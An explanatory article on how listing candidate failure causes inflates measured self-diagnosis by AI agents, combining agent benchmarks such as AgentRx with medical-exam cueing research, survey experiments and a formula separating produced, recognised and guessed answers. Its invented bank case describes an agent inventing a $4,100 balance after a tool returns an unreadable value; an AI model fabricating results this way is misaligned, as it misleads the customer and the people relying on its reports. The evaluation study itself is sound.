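# How showing candidate labels changes the measured ability of AI models to diagnose their own failures

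## What a test of self-diagnosis measures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools such as a database or a web browser and acting on what they return. Agents still fail at many tasks, and an agent that can explain its failure is more useful because it can retry with a correction or warn the person about to rely on the result. Self-diagnosis is a model's account of whether, where and why its own attempt failed. Researchers typically measure it by showing a model the record of a failed attempt, asking for the cause, and comparing the reply with the cause that human annotators settled on.

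The trace is the record of an attempt's messages, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call it a trajectory in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* and point out that many failures are visible only in the trace. A conventional program usually stops with an error message where it breaks, but an agent can make a wrong decision at step 7, carry on, and give a wrong answer dozens of steps later.

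Questions about a trace come in two main forms. In the closed format, the model chooses from a label list, the candidate causes printed in the question. The labels generally come from a failure taxonomy, a fixed set of named and defined failure categories. In the open format, the model gets no list and answers in its own words. The format gap is closed-format accuracy minus open-format accuracy on the same failures.

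Some gap is expected because the two formats set different tasks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize this difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A model has to produce any one of the correct answers when it is given only a question, but it only has to distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones when it is also given one correct answer and several wrong ones.

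### Whether, where and why

Huo and colleagues ask three questions about a failure: whether the agent failed at all, what caused the failure, and at which step it became unavoidable. Psychologists make a related distinction between detection, which is noticing that something is wrong, and identification, which is naming what it is. A model can do one without the other. If a benchmark contains only failed attempts, the answer to the first question is always yes, so the model doesn't need to read the trace to answer it.

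In *AgentRx*, a benchmark of 170 failed traces, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) define where an agent failed as the critical failure step, the earliest failure from which it does not recover. They define why it failed as one of nine categories, including "misinterpretation of tool output", "invention of new information" and "system failure". They gave GPT-5 the traces and the taxonomy, without the extra evidence that their own diagnostic system generates. On traces from a cloud-incident agent, it found the right step 80.2% of the time and the right category 58.7% of the time. On traces from a retail customer-service agent, the figures were 29.9% and 30.8%. The numbered steps in a trace are in effect a list of candidate labels for where the failure occurred. The incident traces have a median length of three steps, against 36 for the retail ones, so part of the 80.2% comes from having few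 steps to choose among.

Misidentifying where a failure occurred can also lead to misidentifying its cause. In one trace from *AgentRx*, the coordinating agent mistakenly treated a PDF as downloaded and based all its later plans on that mistake. The diagnostic system instead located the failure at a safety block much later, at step 51, so it labeled the cause "guardrails triggered", while the annotators had labeled it "invention of new information".

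Research groups categorize failures differently. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tool-use tasks, has 11 categories in two families, tool-call failures and cognitive failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has ten, grouped under reasoning, control flow and action. Both have a label for an agent that stops too early. *AgentRx* has no such label, so an annotator would presumably have to file such a case under failure to follow instructions or the plan. *ProbeAgent* (2026) derives its categories from the failures instead of starting with a list. The system writes an explanation of each failure, builds new tasks that preserve the suspected cause, and groups failures that share a cause. It produced 536 descriptions of failure modes from 1,244 failures, which gives some idea of how much detail a list of nine or eleven categories leaves out.

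Barke and colleagues' three annotators began with no categories. They wrote short free descriptions of every failure they saw, merged them into broader groups, and froze the definitions only when they stopped finding new kinds of failure in new traces. They then labelled the remaining traces from the frozen list. A model that sees this list starts from conclusions the annotators reached by doing the open-format work first.

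### Whose failure, and what kind of access

"The model diagnosed the failure" can describe several different achievements. In *AgentRx*, the model reads traces that other agents produced, so a good score is evidence of skill at reading traces. A model that rereads its own trace may be using the same skill, in which case anyone else with the trace could make the same diagnosis.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a model's self-report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, somebody takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. This is not introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. *In-Context Neurofeedback*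 (2026) gives the contrasting example of hunger, which people know they feel without observing their own behaviour.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In one experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the true setting. In a second experiment, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than chance. These experiments covered only models from mid-2025 and one rather unusual internal quantity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed and cites a model that, after fine-tuning, predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

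Self-diagnosis is more than trace-reading, because it matters whose trace the model is reading. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own turn and counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in success rate when the error is in the model's own turn instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that recovers from 80 in 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models mostly had the knowledge to correct the errors but did not use it. Tsui measured correction rather than explanation, mainly with planted errors, and newer reasoning models may behave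 differently. Even so, a model's score on other agents' traces is a poor substitute for its score on its own.

### One failure, four questions

Take an invented case. A bank customer asks an agent for the balance of a savings account. The agent calls a lookup tool, which returns the status "ok" and, in the balance field, the string "4#1?.x0". The agent tells the customer that the balance is $4,100. A full diagnosis would be that the tool returned an unreadable value and that the agent made up a figure instead of reporting the problem. (The case is less contrived than it looks: *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests models on tool results that carry an "ok" status and no usable value.) A tester could pose the question in any of these ways:

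| Version | Wording | Chance of a blind guess being right |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How did this task go? Explain any problem." | Close to zero |
| Six causes | "Which of these caused the failure?" Misread the request; chose the wrong tool; sent malformed arguments; received corrupted data from a tool; ran out of steps; hit a policy block | 1 in 6 |
| Six causes and an abstention option | The same, plus "cannot be determined" | 1 in 7 |
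| Status field | "End your reply to the customer's request with status: success or status: failure." | 1 in 2 |

To answer the open question, the model has to detect the strange string, connect it with the $4,100 and state the connection. Small changes in wording matter even here, because asking "What went wrong?" would reveal that something had gone wrong.

The six-cause list reveals much more. It shows that the attempt failed, that the cause is one of six, and that corrupted tool data is a possible cause. That last piece of information may be what the model lacked. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* explains that researchers on human examinations call it cueing when test-takers recognise in the options something they could not have produced unaided. Cueing is positive if it leads to a correct response and negative if an attractive wrong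 option draws the test-taker away from one.

A model can also pick the right label by luck. Suppose it can name the cause of 40% of its failures unaided and picks at random among six labels for the rest. On average, it will score 40% plus a sixth of the remaining 60%, or 50%. If it can rule out three wrong labels each time, it will score 60%. Ruling out causes takes some understanding of the trace (in the bank case, the single tool call makes "ran out of steps" implausible), but it is not the same as thinking of the cause. The model may also be able to rule out some labels without the trace, if one label sounds more like an answer than the others. A tester can check for this by showing the list without the trace. The model's accuracy in that test is the evidence-free baseline.

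The label "received corrupted data from a tool" also describes only part of what happened. A model could choose it and get full marks without recognising that it had invented the $4,100. Under the *AgentRx* taxonomy, the better label would probably be "invention of new information", which attributes the fault to the agent.

With an abstention option, the model does not have to name a cause it does not believe in, but the question still presupposes that the attempt failed. The option's wording also matters, because "none of these" is a judgement about the list and "cannot be determined" is a judgement about the evidence. In the bank case, either answer would be wrong, since the trace is sufficient and the cause is on the list. A tester who wants to credit justified abstention therefore needs other traces where abstaining is correct. Barke and colleagues let their diagnosing model answer "inconclusive".

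The status field is a required line in the output where the model must declare success or failure. It lists no causes, so it can test only detection. It also signals to the model, while the model is still answering the customer, that reporting failure is acceptable. A model that always wrote "failure" would be right about every failed attempt, so the field is informative only if the test also includes successful attempts.

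### Construct-irrelevant variance

Specialists in human testing call the attribute that a test should measure its construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on the scores, not of the test itself. The same questions can therefore support one conclusion but not another.

Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the ability, and Messick mentions a propensity to guess as one source. It can make scores too low or too high. A history test written in difficult prose underestimates how much history weak readers know, while clues in the format of a question raise some people's scores by letting them answer correctly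 without using the ability being tested. Haladyna and Downing (2004) later classified these systematic errors, and *How Do Men and Women Perceive a High-Stakes Test Situation?* (Leiner, Scherndl and Ortner, 2018) cites their taxonomy for the claim that test anxiety is one of the most common sources. Systematic errors do not cancel out over many questions as random ones tend to, so a longer test with the same label list would have the same fault.

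Strictly speaking, "variance" refers to differences between test-takers. If showing a list of labels raised every model's score by ten points, their ranking would stay the same, but a statement such as "this model can explain half its failures" would be false. If the list raised some models' scores more than others', the ranking could be wrong too. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when graded on free answers instead of multiple-choice ones, although the questions covered general knowledge and science, not failure diagnosis.

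The open format can also distort the score. Testers often grade free answers by answer matching, in which a second model checks the reply against a reference answer. A model may understand what happened but write "I gave the customer a wrong balance", which is true but too vague for a strict matcher to accept. This irrelevant difficulty lowers the open-format score and widens the format gap, so the gap cannot be read simply as the amount by which the list inflates the score.

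*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) reports that Borsboom, and Lissitz and colleagues, object to Messick's account because it defines validity so broadly that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. Borsboom instead asks whether a real attribute causes the scores. I doubt the dispute changes much in practice for self-diagnosis.

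 Either way the experiment is the same: take away the list, or the trace, and see how far the score moves.

### Two claims that one score can support

What counts as irrelevant depends on what the test is claimed to measure, and Messick calls the issue "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But a test of "mathematical power" should measure that skill, because American mathematics teachers had defined this broader construct to include communication.

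Suppose a model scores 60% when it chooses the cause of its failure from a list of six, and the developer concludes that it can work out why it failed. Any success that depends on the list is then construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from something other than the ability being tested. An agent working in a bank has no list that includes the right answer. It would have to work out by itself that a balance was unreadable before it could retry the lookup or warn the customer. The list can make a large difference. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), two models named the cause of a robot's perception failures about four times in ten with options and less than one time in ten without.

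A test of whether a model can sort failures into a company's categories should include the list of categories, because the model can't sort failures into categories it has never seen. Bandi and colleagues, for example, had an automated system assign categories to roughly 6,900 failures and found that 63.3% were cognitive and 36.7% were tool-related. This result depends on consistent sorting, not on any model's ability to think of the categories.

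Even when a test measures only how well a model sorts failures into given categories, the names and definitions of those categories are the only part of the label list that belongs to the task. Correct answers that come from lucky guesses or from favouring the first label don't show sorting ability. A high sorting score also doesn't show how the model would handle a failure that its developers never thought to name.

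## What examinations and surveys of people show about answer options

Medical schools have compared exam questions with and without answer options since at least the 1970s, because doctors must diagnose patients without a list to choose from. A doctor who can only recognise the right diagnosis may fail to think of it on the ward. Researchers can give similar students the same question with and without options, and count how many answers differ.

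### Answers gained and lost

Options can turn a wrong answer into a right one (positive cueing) or a right answer into a wrong one (negative cueing). Schuwirth and colleagues (1996) counted both in *Computerized Long-Menu Questions as an Alternative to Open-Ended Questions in Computerized Assessment*. They compared multiple-choice and open questions with "long-menu" questions, where the student types an answer and selects the matching entry from a very long list. Answers changed in both directions, and considerably more often between long menus and multiple choice than between long menus and open questions. Short lists of options therefore led students to some wrong answers as well as some right ones. Palmer and Devitt (2007), in *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, report that the effect is usually positive, citing a separate 1996 paper on cueing by Schuwirth,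 van der Vleuten and Donkers.

The gains can be very large on a single question. *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot at Imperial College London in which 266 medical students typed answers of one to three words to 15 clinical questions, then answered the same questions with options. More students were right with options on all 15. One question described a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones. Only 42 students suggested testing for ketones unaided, and another 165 chose the test from the list. If the 224 students who missed it had guessed blindly among the usual five options, only about 45 would have been right. Most of the 165 probably recognised that the test made sense but had not thought of it themselves.

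Students in the pilot always saw the open version first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the question. Sam, Field and colleagues (2018), in *Very-short-answer questions*, addressed this by randomising 299 students to one order or the other. van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, repeated the design in Leiden, with teachers who had little experience of writing such questions. Their 375 students came from a first-year course on metabolism and a second-year course on abdominal diseases. Nobody could return to the first half of the test after starting the second. The average scores were:

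| Course | Open, answered first | Closed, answered first | Closed, after open | Open, after closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 57.0% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| Second-year | 51.6% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 58.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between students who first saw the questions with answer options and students who first saw them without. Those given options scored 14 points higher in the first-year course and 18 points higher in the second-year course.

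Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) argue in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* that comparing the same student's answers in both formats requires the strong assumption that seeing a question twice brings no benefit. In the table, Leiden students who had already tried the open version scored about 4 points higher on the closed version in one course, and 2.5 points higher in the other, than students seeing the questions for the first time. The benefit looks real but much smaller than the effect of showing the options.

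Seeing the options can also raise people's scores when they later answer an open version of the question. First-year students who had already seen the options scored 72.3% on the open version, 15 points higher than those who had not. In the second-year course, the difference was 7 points. Researchers who want unaided answers therefore need to collect them before showing the options.

Among students who took the open version first, the median first-year student moved from wrong to right on 20.0% of questions and from right to wrong on 4.0%. For second-year students, the figures were 20.8% and 4.2%. In both years, gains outnumbered losses by roughly five to one. The rates varied widely between questions. On one first-year question, 62.5% of students moved from wrong to right, compared with a median of 14.3% across the questions.

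(The study's abstract is confusing on this point. It presents 20% and 4% as the rates of positive cueing for multiple choice and for short answers, but they are the rates for the two orders of testing. Students who saw the options first had less to gain, because they could carry a remembered option into the open version.)

The largest of these studies is Sam, Westacott and colleagues' *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), in which 1,417 student volunteers from 20 British medical schools answered 50 questions first without answer options and then with five options each. Scores were 21 points higher with options. Students who had got a question wrong without options chose the right option 42.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing.

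The 42.7% and the Leiden figure have different denominators. The British figure covers only questions that students had first got wrong, while the Leiden figure, which is about half as large, covers all questions. Second-year students in Leiden got about 48% of the questions wrong unaided, and 20.8 is about 43% of 48. The same rough calculation for the first-year course gives 47%. In both countries, students who could not produce an answer could pick it out from the options a little less than half the time.

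Some of those successes were guesses. Van Wijk and colleagues say they could not separate guessing from cueing, because both produce a wrong open answer followed by a right choice. The British comparison with 20% shows only that blind guessing cannot explain the whole gain. A student might have recognised the answer, or ruled out two options and guessed among the other three.

### There is no standard size for the gap

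Palmer and Devitt mention a reported 11-point advantage for multiple choice. The figure appears to come from *A Solution to the Cueing Effects of Multiple-Choice Questions* (Veloski and colleagues, 1993), in which 34 students answered equivalent questions in both formats. The advantage is not constant, since it doubled to 22 points when 16 of those students took a harder set of questions.

The gap probably grows with difficulty because a student who can answer a question unaided has nothing to gain from the options. Weaker students should benefit more for the same reason. When Newble, Baxter and Elmslie tested students and qualified doctors in *A comparison of multiple-choice tests and free-response tests* (1979), the difference between formats was greater for the junior and less competent students than for the more competent doctors.

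Preparation may also affect the gap between formats. Virginia Tech Carilion (2023), an American medical school, told its anatomy students in advance that examinations would include fill-in-the-blank questions. In the first block of the course, students averaged 88.6% on multiple choice and 65.9% on the blanks. In the next two blocks, they scored two or three points higher on the blanks than on multiple choice. The school had predicted that students would adapt how they studied, which may explain the reversal. But a change in the relative difficulty of the questions could also explain it, since the first examination had 10 multiple-choice questions and 42 blanks, which may have covered different material.

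Combining studies has not settled the size of the gap. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) pooled six groups of students and at first found no reliable difference. One study, by Dhok and colleagues, had found higher scores without options. After Sher's team removed it, scores were 0.86 standard deviations higher with multiple choice, a large effect. Dhok's team had marked the short answers by hand, so generous marking could explain their result. Still, the five remaining groups came from only two studies, one of them the Leiden experiment, so the pooled figure adds little independent evidence.

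Mee and colleagues ran a stricter test inside a real American internal medicine examination. They randomly assigned each student two experimental questions with options and two without, and no student saw the same question in both forms. The versions without options were generally harder. Careless question-writing or lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap, because professionals had written the questions and marks counted.

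Their preparation for the experiment also showed that options can serve a legitimate purpose by clarifying what a question asks. The team started with 100 multiple-choice questions and deleted the options. Three physicians then rejected the questions that had become ambiguous, which left 71. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is clear when five laboratory tests follow it. Without them, a student could reasonably propose a scan, a biopsy or a longer conversation with the patient. Some students in Leiden complained of similar ambiguity, saying they could not tell how specific an answer the examiners wanted. Deleting the options without screening the questions can therefore make the open version harder for reasons unrelated to what students know.

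### A list that students cannot browse

Long-menu questions help show which feature of a list matters. Rotthoff, Baehring and colleagues (2006) tested a version in *Comparison between Long-Menu and Open-Ended Questions in computerized medical assessments*. A student who typed "keto" would see ketoacidosis, ketoconazole, ketolides and ketotifen, and could select one. The full list had more than 500 terms. The computer could mark the answer automatically, as with multiple choice, but the student had to think of a word before any options appeared.

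The researchers randomly assigned 146 students, of whom 142 sat the examination, to answer nine questions by long menu or in their own words. Scores averaged 73.3% with the long menu and 73.5% with students' own words. Nine questions are too few to rule out a small difference, but Schuwirth and colleagues had also found long-menu scores to be similar to open-answer scores and significantly different from multiple-choice scores.

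*Comparison of long-menu and single-best-answer multiple choice questions* (Cerutti, Stollar and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Geneva that compared long menus with ordinary multiple choice, using 88 experimental questions embedded in 22 real examinations. For each question, about half of the students received a short list, usually of five options, and the rest received a long menu. Students chose correctly 77.8% of the time from the short lists and 71.5% from the long menus. This gap of about 6 points is smaller than those in Leiden and Britain. One likely reason is that the Geneva students already did well on these questions, which left less room for improvement. The team also chose questions that were easy to convert to long menus, and such questions probably depend less on their short lists of options.

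On the long menus, where students had to think of an answer first, 54.4% of their wrong answers did not appear among the wrong options on the corresponding short lists. A student who had one of these answers in mind would have found it missing from the short list and had to think again. Showing options can therefore improve a score by leaving out the test-taker's own error, even if the right option does not look familiar.

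### Test-wiseness

Some people choose well because they are good at taking tests. Test-wiseness is the skill of using clues in the options, or in the way the question fits them, to find the right answer without the relevant knowledge. Here is an invented example:

A trabic filter protects a pump because it

- A. always prevents every kind of damage
- B. stops most trabs from reaching the pump's moving parts
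- C. noise from the motor
- D. never needs cleaning

Trabic filters do not exist, but B is the obvious choice because it repeats a word from the question, is the longest option, and uses "most" to make a cautious claim. C does not complete the sentence, and A and D make absolute claims, which a single exception would disprove. The University of Hamburg's *Avoidance of Cues* warns teachers about all of these clues, and about putting the right answer only in positions C and D. Radboud University's *Meerkeuzetoets maken*, a guide to writing multiple-choice tests, advises against "never" and "always" because students can guess that such options are wrong.

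In an examination on pumps, marks earned through test-wiseness are construct-irrelevant variance, because they don't reflect knowledge of pumps. Careful writing can remove many of the clues. Palmer and Devitt checked 50 multiple-choice questions from a surgery course for flaws such as absolute terms and repeated words. They also checked whether someone could work out each answer with the options hidden, which is known as the "cover test". Eighty per cent of the questions passed this test and had no flaws, and only one had serious faults. Test-wiseness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the format gap in well-made examinations, and Mee and colleagues still found a gap with professionally edited questions.

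A question can reveal its answer even when it doesn't list answer options. In *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, people read sentences that are easy to misinterpret and then answered questions about them. Accuracy was relatively high when the question named the answer, as in "Did the storekeeper have a van?", and rather low when it did not, as in "Whose was the van?" A storekeeper plausibly has a van, so a person could answer "yes" without reading the sentence.

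### Surveys: a list changes what people report

Examination questions have right answers, so the effect of listing options can be described as a change in score. In opinion surveys, a list can change how often people give a particular answer. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) describes experiments in which random groups of Americans received the same question with or without a list. One question asked for the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was listed, but only about 5% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer that fit that category.

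The list changed the distribution of answers, but it is hard to say which figure is closer to what people believe, because the experiment has no outside record of their values. Many parents may value independent thinking so much that they take it for granted, and the list reminded them of it. Or they may never have considered it but liked the sound of it. Some may have expressed a similar idea in words that the researchers filed under another heading.

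Inviting people to go beyond a list of options may do little to reduce the list's influence. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. One version offered four problems that people rarely mention unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. It also said they could name a different problem. Sixty per cent chose one of the four, whereas about 2% mentioned any of them when the question had no list. People seem to take a list as a guide to the kind of answer the questioner wants, even when they are told they can answer outside it. If a survey's list omits an important problem, very few people may therefore name it.

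The format does not always matter so much. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* concerns misinformation that continues to influence people after a correction. When participants had to draw inferences from what they had read, open and closed questions produced very similar patterns of results. The closed questions required a more considered judgement than a simple yes or no, which may have encouraged people to recall the report instead of choosing what looked familiar. For factual questions, however, the correction had a measurable effect in the closed format but not in the open one, so the choice of format could have changed a researcher's conclusion about whether the correction worked.

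### Symptom checklists: recoveries or false alarms?

Drug trials have a similar problem, though the truth is more definite. Researchers can ask patients an open question, such as whether they have had any problems since starting treatment, or give them a checklist of symptoms. *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events* (Bent, Padula and Avins, 2006) compared the methods in 214 men with symptoms of an enlarged prostate who had been taking a placebo for a month. Each man was randomly assigned one of two open questions or a checklist of 53 common side effects. Of the men given the checklist, 77% reported at least one problem, compared with 14% and 13% of those asked the open questions. The checklist produced 238 reported problems in total, and the open questions produced 11 and 14.

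None of the 238 can have been caused by a drug, because there was no drug. The men may still have had the symptoms, since many older men have headaches, sleep badly or feel tired in any given month. The checklist may have been a fairly accurate record of how they felt but a very poor record of side effects. A tick on a checklist can correctly report a symptom even when the treatment did not cause it.

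Failure labels have the same ambiguity. A model that selects "received corrupted data from a tool" may be right that the data was corrupt but wrong that it caused the failure.

A trial can separate the claims by giving the same checklist to patients on the drug and patients on a placebo. In an invented example, 30% of patients on the drug and 25% on the placebo tick "headache", so the best estimate is that the drug causes headaches in 5 of every 100 patients. If an open question had produced reports from 6% and 2%, the estimate would have been 4 in 100. In this example, the checklist multiplies reports from patients on the drug by five but raises the estimate of headaches caused by the drug by only 1 in 100 patients.

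Real checklists uncover some problems that matter. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies and found that patients reported more problems when asked more specific questions. Six of the studies suggested that patients reported the more severe or bothersome problems in response to an initial open question, and some milder ones only when asked about them specifically. But in two studies, patients reported some quite severe problems only in an interview. The extra reports are therefore a mixture, and counting them cannot show how many are real problems that would otherwise have been missed. To find out, researchers need a comparison group or independent evidence of what happened to each patient.

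### Ranking and level

Many testing specialists defend closed formats, with good evidence. In *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, Michael Rodriguez (2003) combined 56 correlations from 29 studies that tested people in both formats. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores in one format perfectly predict scores in the other. The average correlation was close to 1 when both versions used the same stem (the question without its options). It was lower when the stems differed, especially when the open questions called for essays.

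Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, argues from a long review of the literature that multiple-choice and open questions measure essentially the same thing in medicine and the sciences, and that multiple-choice scores may better predict a doctor's later performance. Multiple choice is also cheaper, and examiners cannot disagree about the marks. Hift suggests that medical schools consider dropping open questions from final written examinations. But his strongest figures on cost and reliability concern essays, and very short answers are much quicker to mark. Teachers in Leiden needed about two minutes to review a whole class's answers to one question, not counting discussions with colleagues.

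These arguments support using closed tests to rank people, but they do not show how much anyone can do without the options, because a correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. For example, three students might answer 20%, 40% and 60% of the questions correctly unaided. If options let each of them also get 40% of the remaining questions right, which is close to the rate in the British study, their scores rise to 52%, 64% and 76%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, but with a pass mark of 60% in both formats, one student passes without options and two pass with them. The weakest student gains 32 points and the strongest 16, so the class also looks more equal than it is.

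In real data, too, the answer format can affect average scores separately from how students rank. Schuwirth and colleagues found that long-menu scores correlated more strongly with multiple-choice scores than with open-question scores, but were at about the same level as the open-question scores and differed significantly from the multiple-choice scores. In Geneva, short lists and long menus separated strong students from weak ones equally well, although their average scores differed by 6 points.

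Options may also make the ranking less precise. Rodriguez corrected his correlations for measurement error, so they estimate how closely the formats would agree if both tests were perfectly reliable, which actual tests are not. In the first-year course in Leiden, a standard measure of reliability, which is higher when students' answers to different questions are more consistent, was 0.74 for the open questions and 0.57 for multiple choice. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason, according to the study. The second-year figures were much closer, at 0.87 and 0.83. Mee and colleagues also point out that open questions take longer, so an examination of fixed duration can include fewer of them.

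Palmer and Devitt accept that cueing raises scores but argue that this may not matter if the open questions add no further information, since examiners could adjust the grades. A medical school can do this by setting a separate pass mark for each format, but not by subtracting a standard 11 points, because the gap depends on the questions and the students. A separate pass mark does not help someone who wants to know how often a doctor will think of the ketone test, or how often an AI agent can explain its own failures. Measuring either requires a test without the list of answers.

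Rodriguez's evidence also comes from people. Even the ranking may be less reliable for language models, since several changed rank between the two formats in Chandak and colleagues' comparison.

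## How much a label list adds to a diagnosis score

A model that picks the right cause from a list may have already worked it out, recognised it on the list, or guessed. Accuracy with the list counts all three as correct. A tester can estimate how much each contributes by giving the model the same failures with and without the list, though the estimate depends on some assumptions.

### Produced, recognised or guessed

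Let k be the share of failures whose cause the model can produce unaided, which is its open-format accuracy. Let r be the share of the remaining failures where it recognises the right cause on seeing it listed. On everything else, suppose that it guesses blindly among m labels and is right 1/m of the time. Closed-format accuracy, P, is then:

P = k + (1 − k) × (r + (1 − r)/m)

The tester knows m and can measure P and k, which leaves r:

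r = ((P − k)/(1 − k) − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The fraction (P − k)/(1 − k) is the model's success rate, with the list, on failures it could not diagnose without one. The rest of the formula corrects for blind guessing. The British medical students chose the right one of five options on 42.7% of the questions they had first got wrong, so their r is (0.427 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.28. By this estimate, they recognised a little over a quarter of the answers they had failed to produce, and the rest of their gain came from guessing.

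Examiners have an older correction for guessing that needs only the closed test score: (P − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m), where P is the score and m is the number of options. It turns a score of 50% on four-option questions into 33%. That 33% includes both answers the test-taker would have produced unaided and answers they recognised on the page, and only an open test can separate the two.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a person's ability to their chance of answering each question correctly, handles guessing in a similar way. Its three-parameter version sets that chance at c + (1 − c) × f, where f climbs from 0 to 1 as ability rises. The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate of somebody with almost no ability. It corresponds to 1/m above, but researchers estimate it from the answers. It is lower than 1/m when a wrong option is tempting, and higher when even weak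 test-takers can rule out an option. Estimating c well requires many test-takers, some of them very weak, but most studies of failure diagnosis have only a handful of models.

### Robot failures with known causes

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, the robot study mentioned earlier, is one of the few to try both formats on the same failures. Eshika Pathak and Leela Krishna simulated a robot arm that had to pick up a named object and carry it somewhere. They caused each failure themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis. In the detection failures, the robot could not find its target because another object hid 40–95% of the target, the target was absent, the instruction used a name the robot did not know, or the lights were dim. In the grasp failures, the object slipped out of the gripper because the grip was too weak or the object was too heavy or too slippery.

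Six open vision-language models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters each, saw eight camera frames from an episode and chose a cause from a list. In the first round, they could also answer that the cause could not be determined, and how often they did depended heavily on that option's position in the list. In the forced-answer round, the option was removed and the models were told to choose even if they were uncertain. In a free-form probe, Pixtral-12B and Cosmos3-Nano had to state the cause of each detection failure in their own words.

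| Detection failures | Pixtral-12B | Cosmos3-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with four causes listed (P) | 0.417 | 0.389 |
| Accuracy with no list (k) | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Closed score: produced unaided | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Closed score: recognised | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Closed score: guessed | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The last three rows come from the formula. They make lucky guessing the largest part of both scores.

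The open scores were low because the models gave other explanations, even though any mention of the true cause counted as correct. When something hid the target, Pixtral blamed the position of the gripper. Cosmos3-Nano described the arm moving the wrong way and reported a milk carton that was hidden from view. Neither model mentioned the lighting in the dim episodes. None of the four listed causes involved the gripper, so the list also ruled out Pixtral's usual wrong answer, much as the short lists in Geneva left out the wrong answers that many students had in mind.

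### What 36 episodes can support

Pixtral's score of 0.417 is 15 correct answers out of 36, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.58. The low end of that range gives a negative r, which is impossible, and the high end gives an r of 0.39. If Pixtral had recognised nothing and guessed at every failure it could not diagnose unaided, it would still have got about 11 right, so the estimate that it recognised anything rests on about four episodes.

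Blind guessing may also be too low a baseline. The four causes of the detection failures were not equally common, so always naming the most common one gives an accuracy of 0.306. This majority-class baseline is well inside the interval around Pixtral's score. Replacing 1/m with 0.306 in the formula lowers Cosmos3-Nano's r from 0.19 to 0.12.

Models seem to favour one label. On the grasp failures, five of the six models scored exactly 0.314 (11 out of 35) in the forced-answer round. The most likely explanation is that each named one cause nearly every time, and that it wasn't the most common cause, since always naming that one would have scored 0.400.

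Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano were also the two best of the six models on detection failures in the forced-answer round. The other four scored between 0.167 and 0.306, and the average for all six was 0.29. The top scores in a small, noisy test usually owe something to luck, so both would probably do worse on new episodes. (The paper's abstract puts every model at or below the majority-class baseline when it sees only camera frames. These two scores are above it, by four episodes and three.)

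The evidence for the format gap itself is stronger. Pixtral gave 15 correct answers with the list and 3 without it, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The data cannot show how much of the gap came from recognising causes and how much from guessing.

### Ruling labels out, and falling for them

The formula does not account for a model that can tell some labels are wrong without recognising the cause. Suppose Pixtral could always rule out one wrong label and then guessed among the other three. The same two scores would then imply that it recognised the cause of only 5% of the failures, instead of 14%, and guessed right on 29%. The accuracy figures fit both accounts equally well. However, Pixtral could not always have ruled out two wrong labels, because it would then have scored at least 0.54.

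Elimination can lead to the right answer only if that answer is on the list. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 diagnostic cases, out of 70, whose correct diagnosis was missing from the options. Some of the models it tested divide all their probability among the listed options, so they can be highly confident in a wrong diagnosis just because the other options are less plausible. An agent's developers run the same risk if their failure taxonomy has no category for what went wrong.

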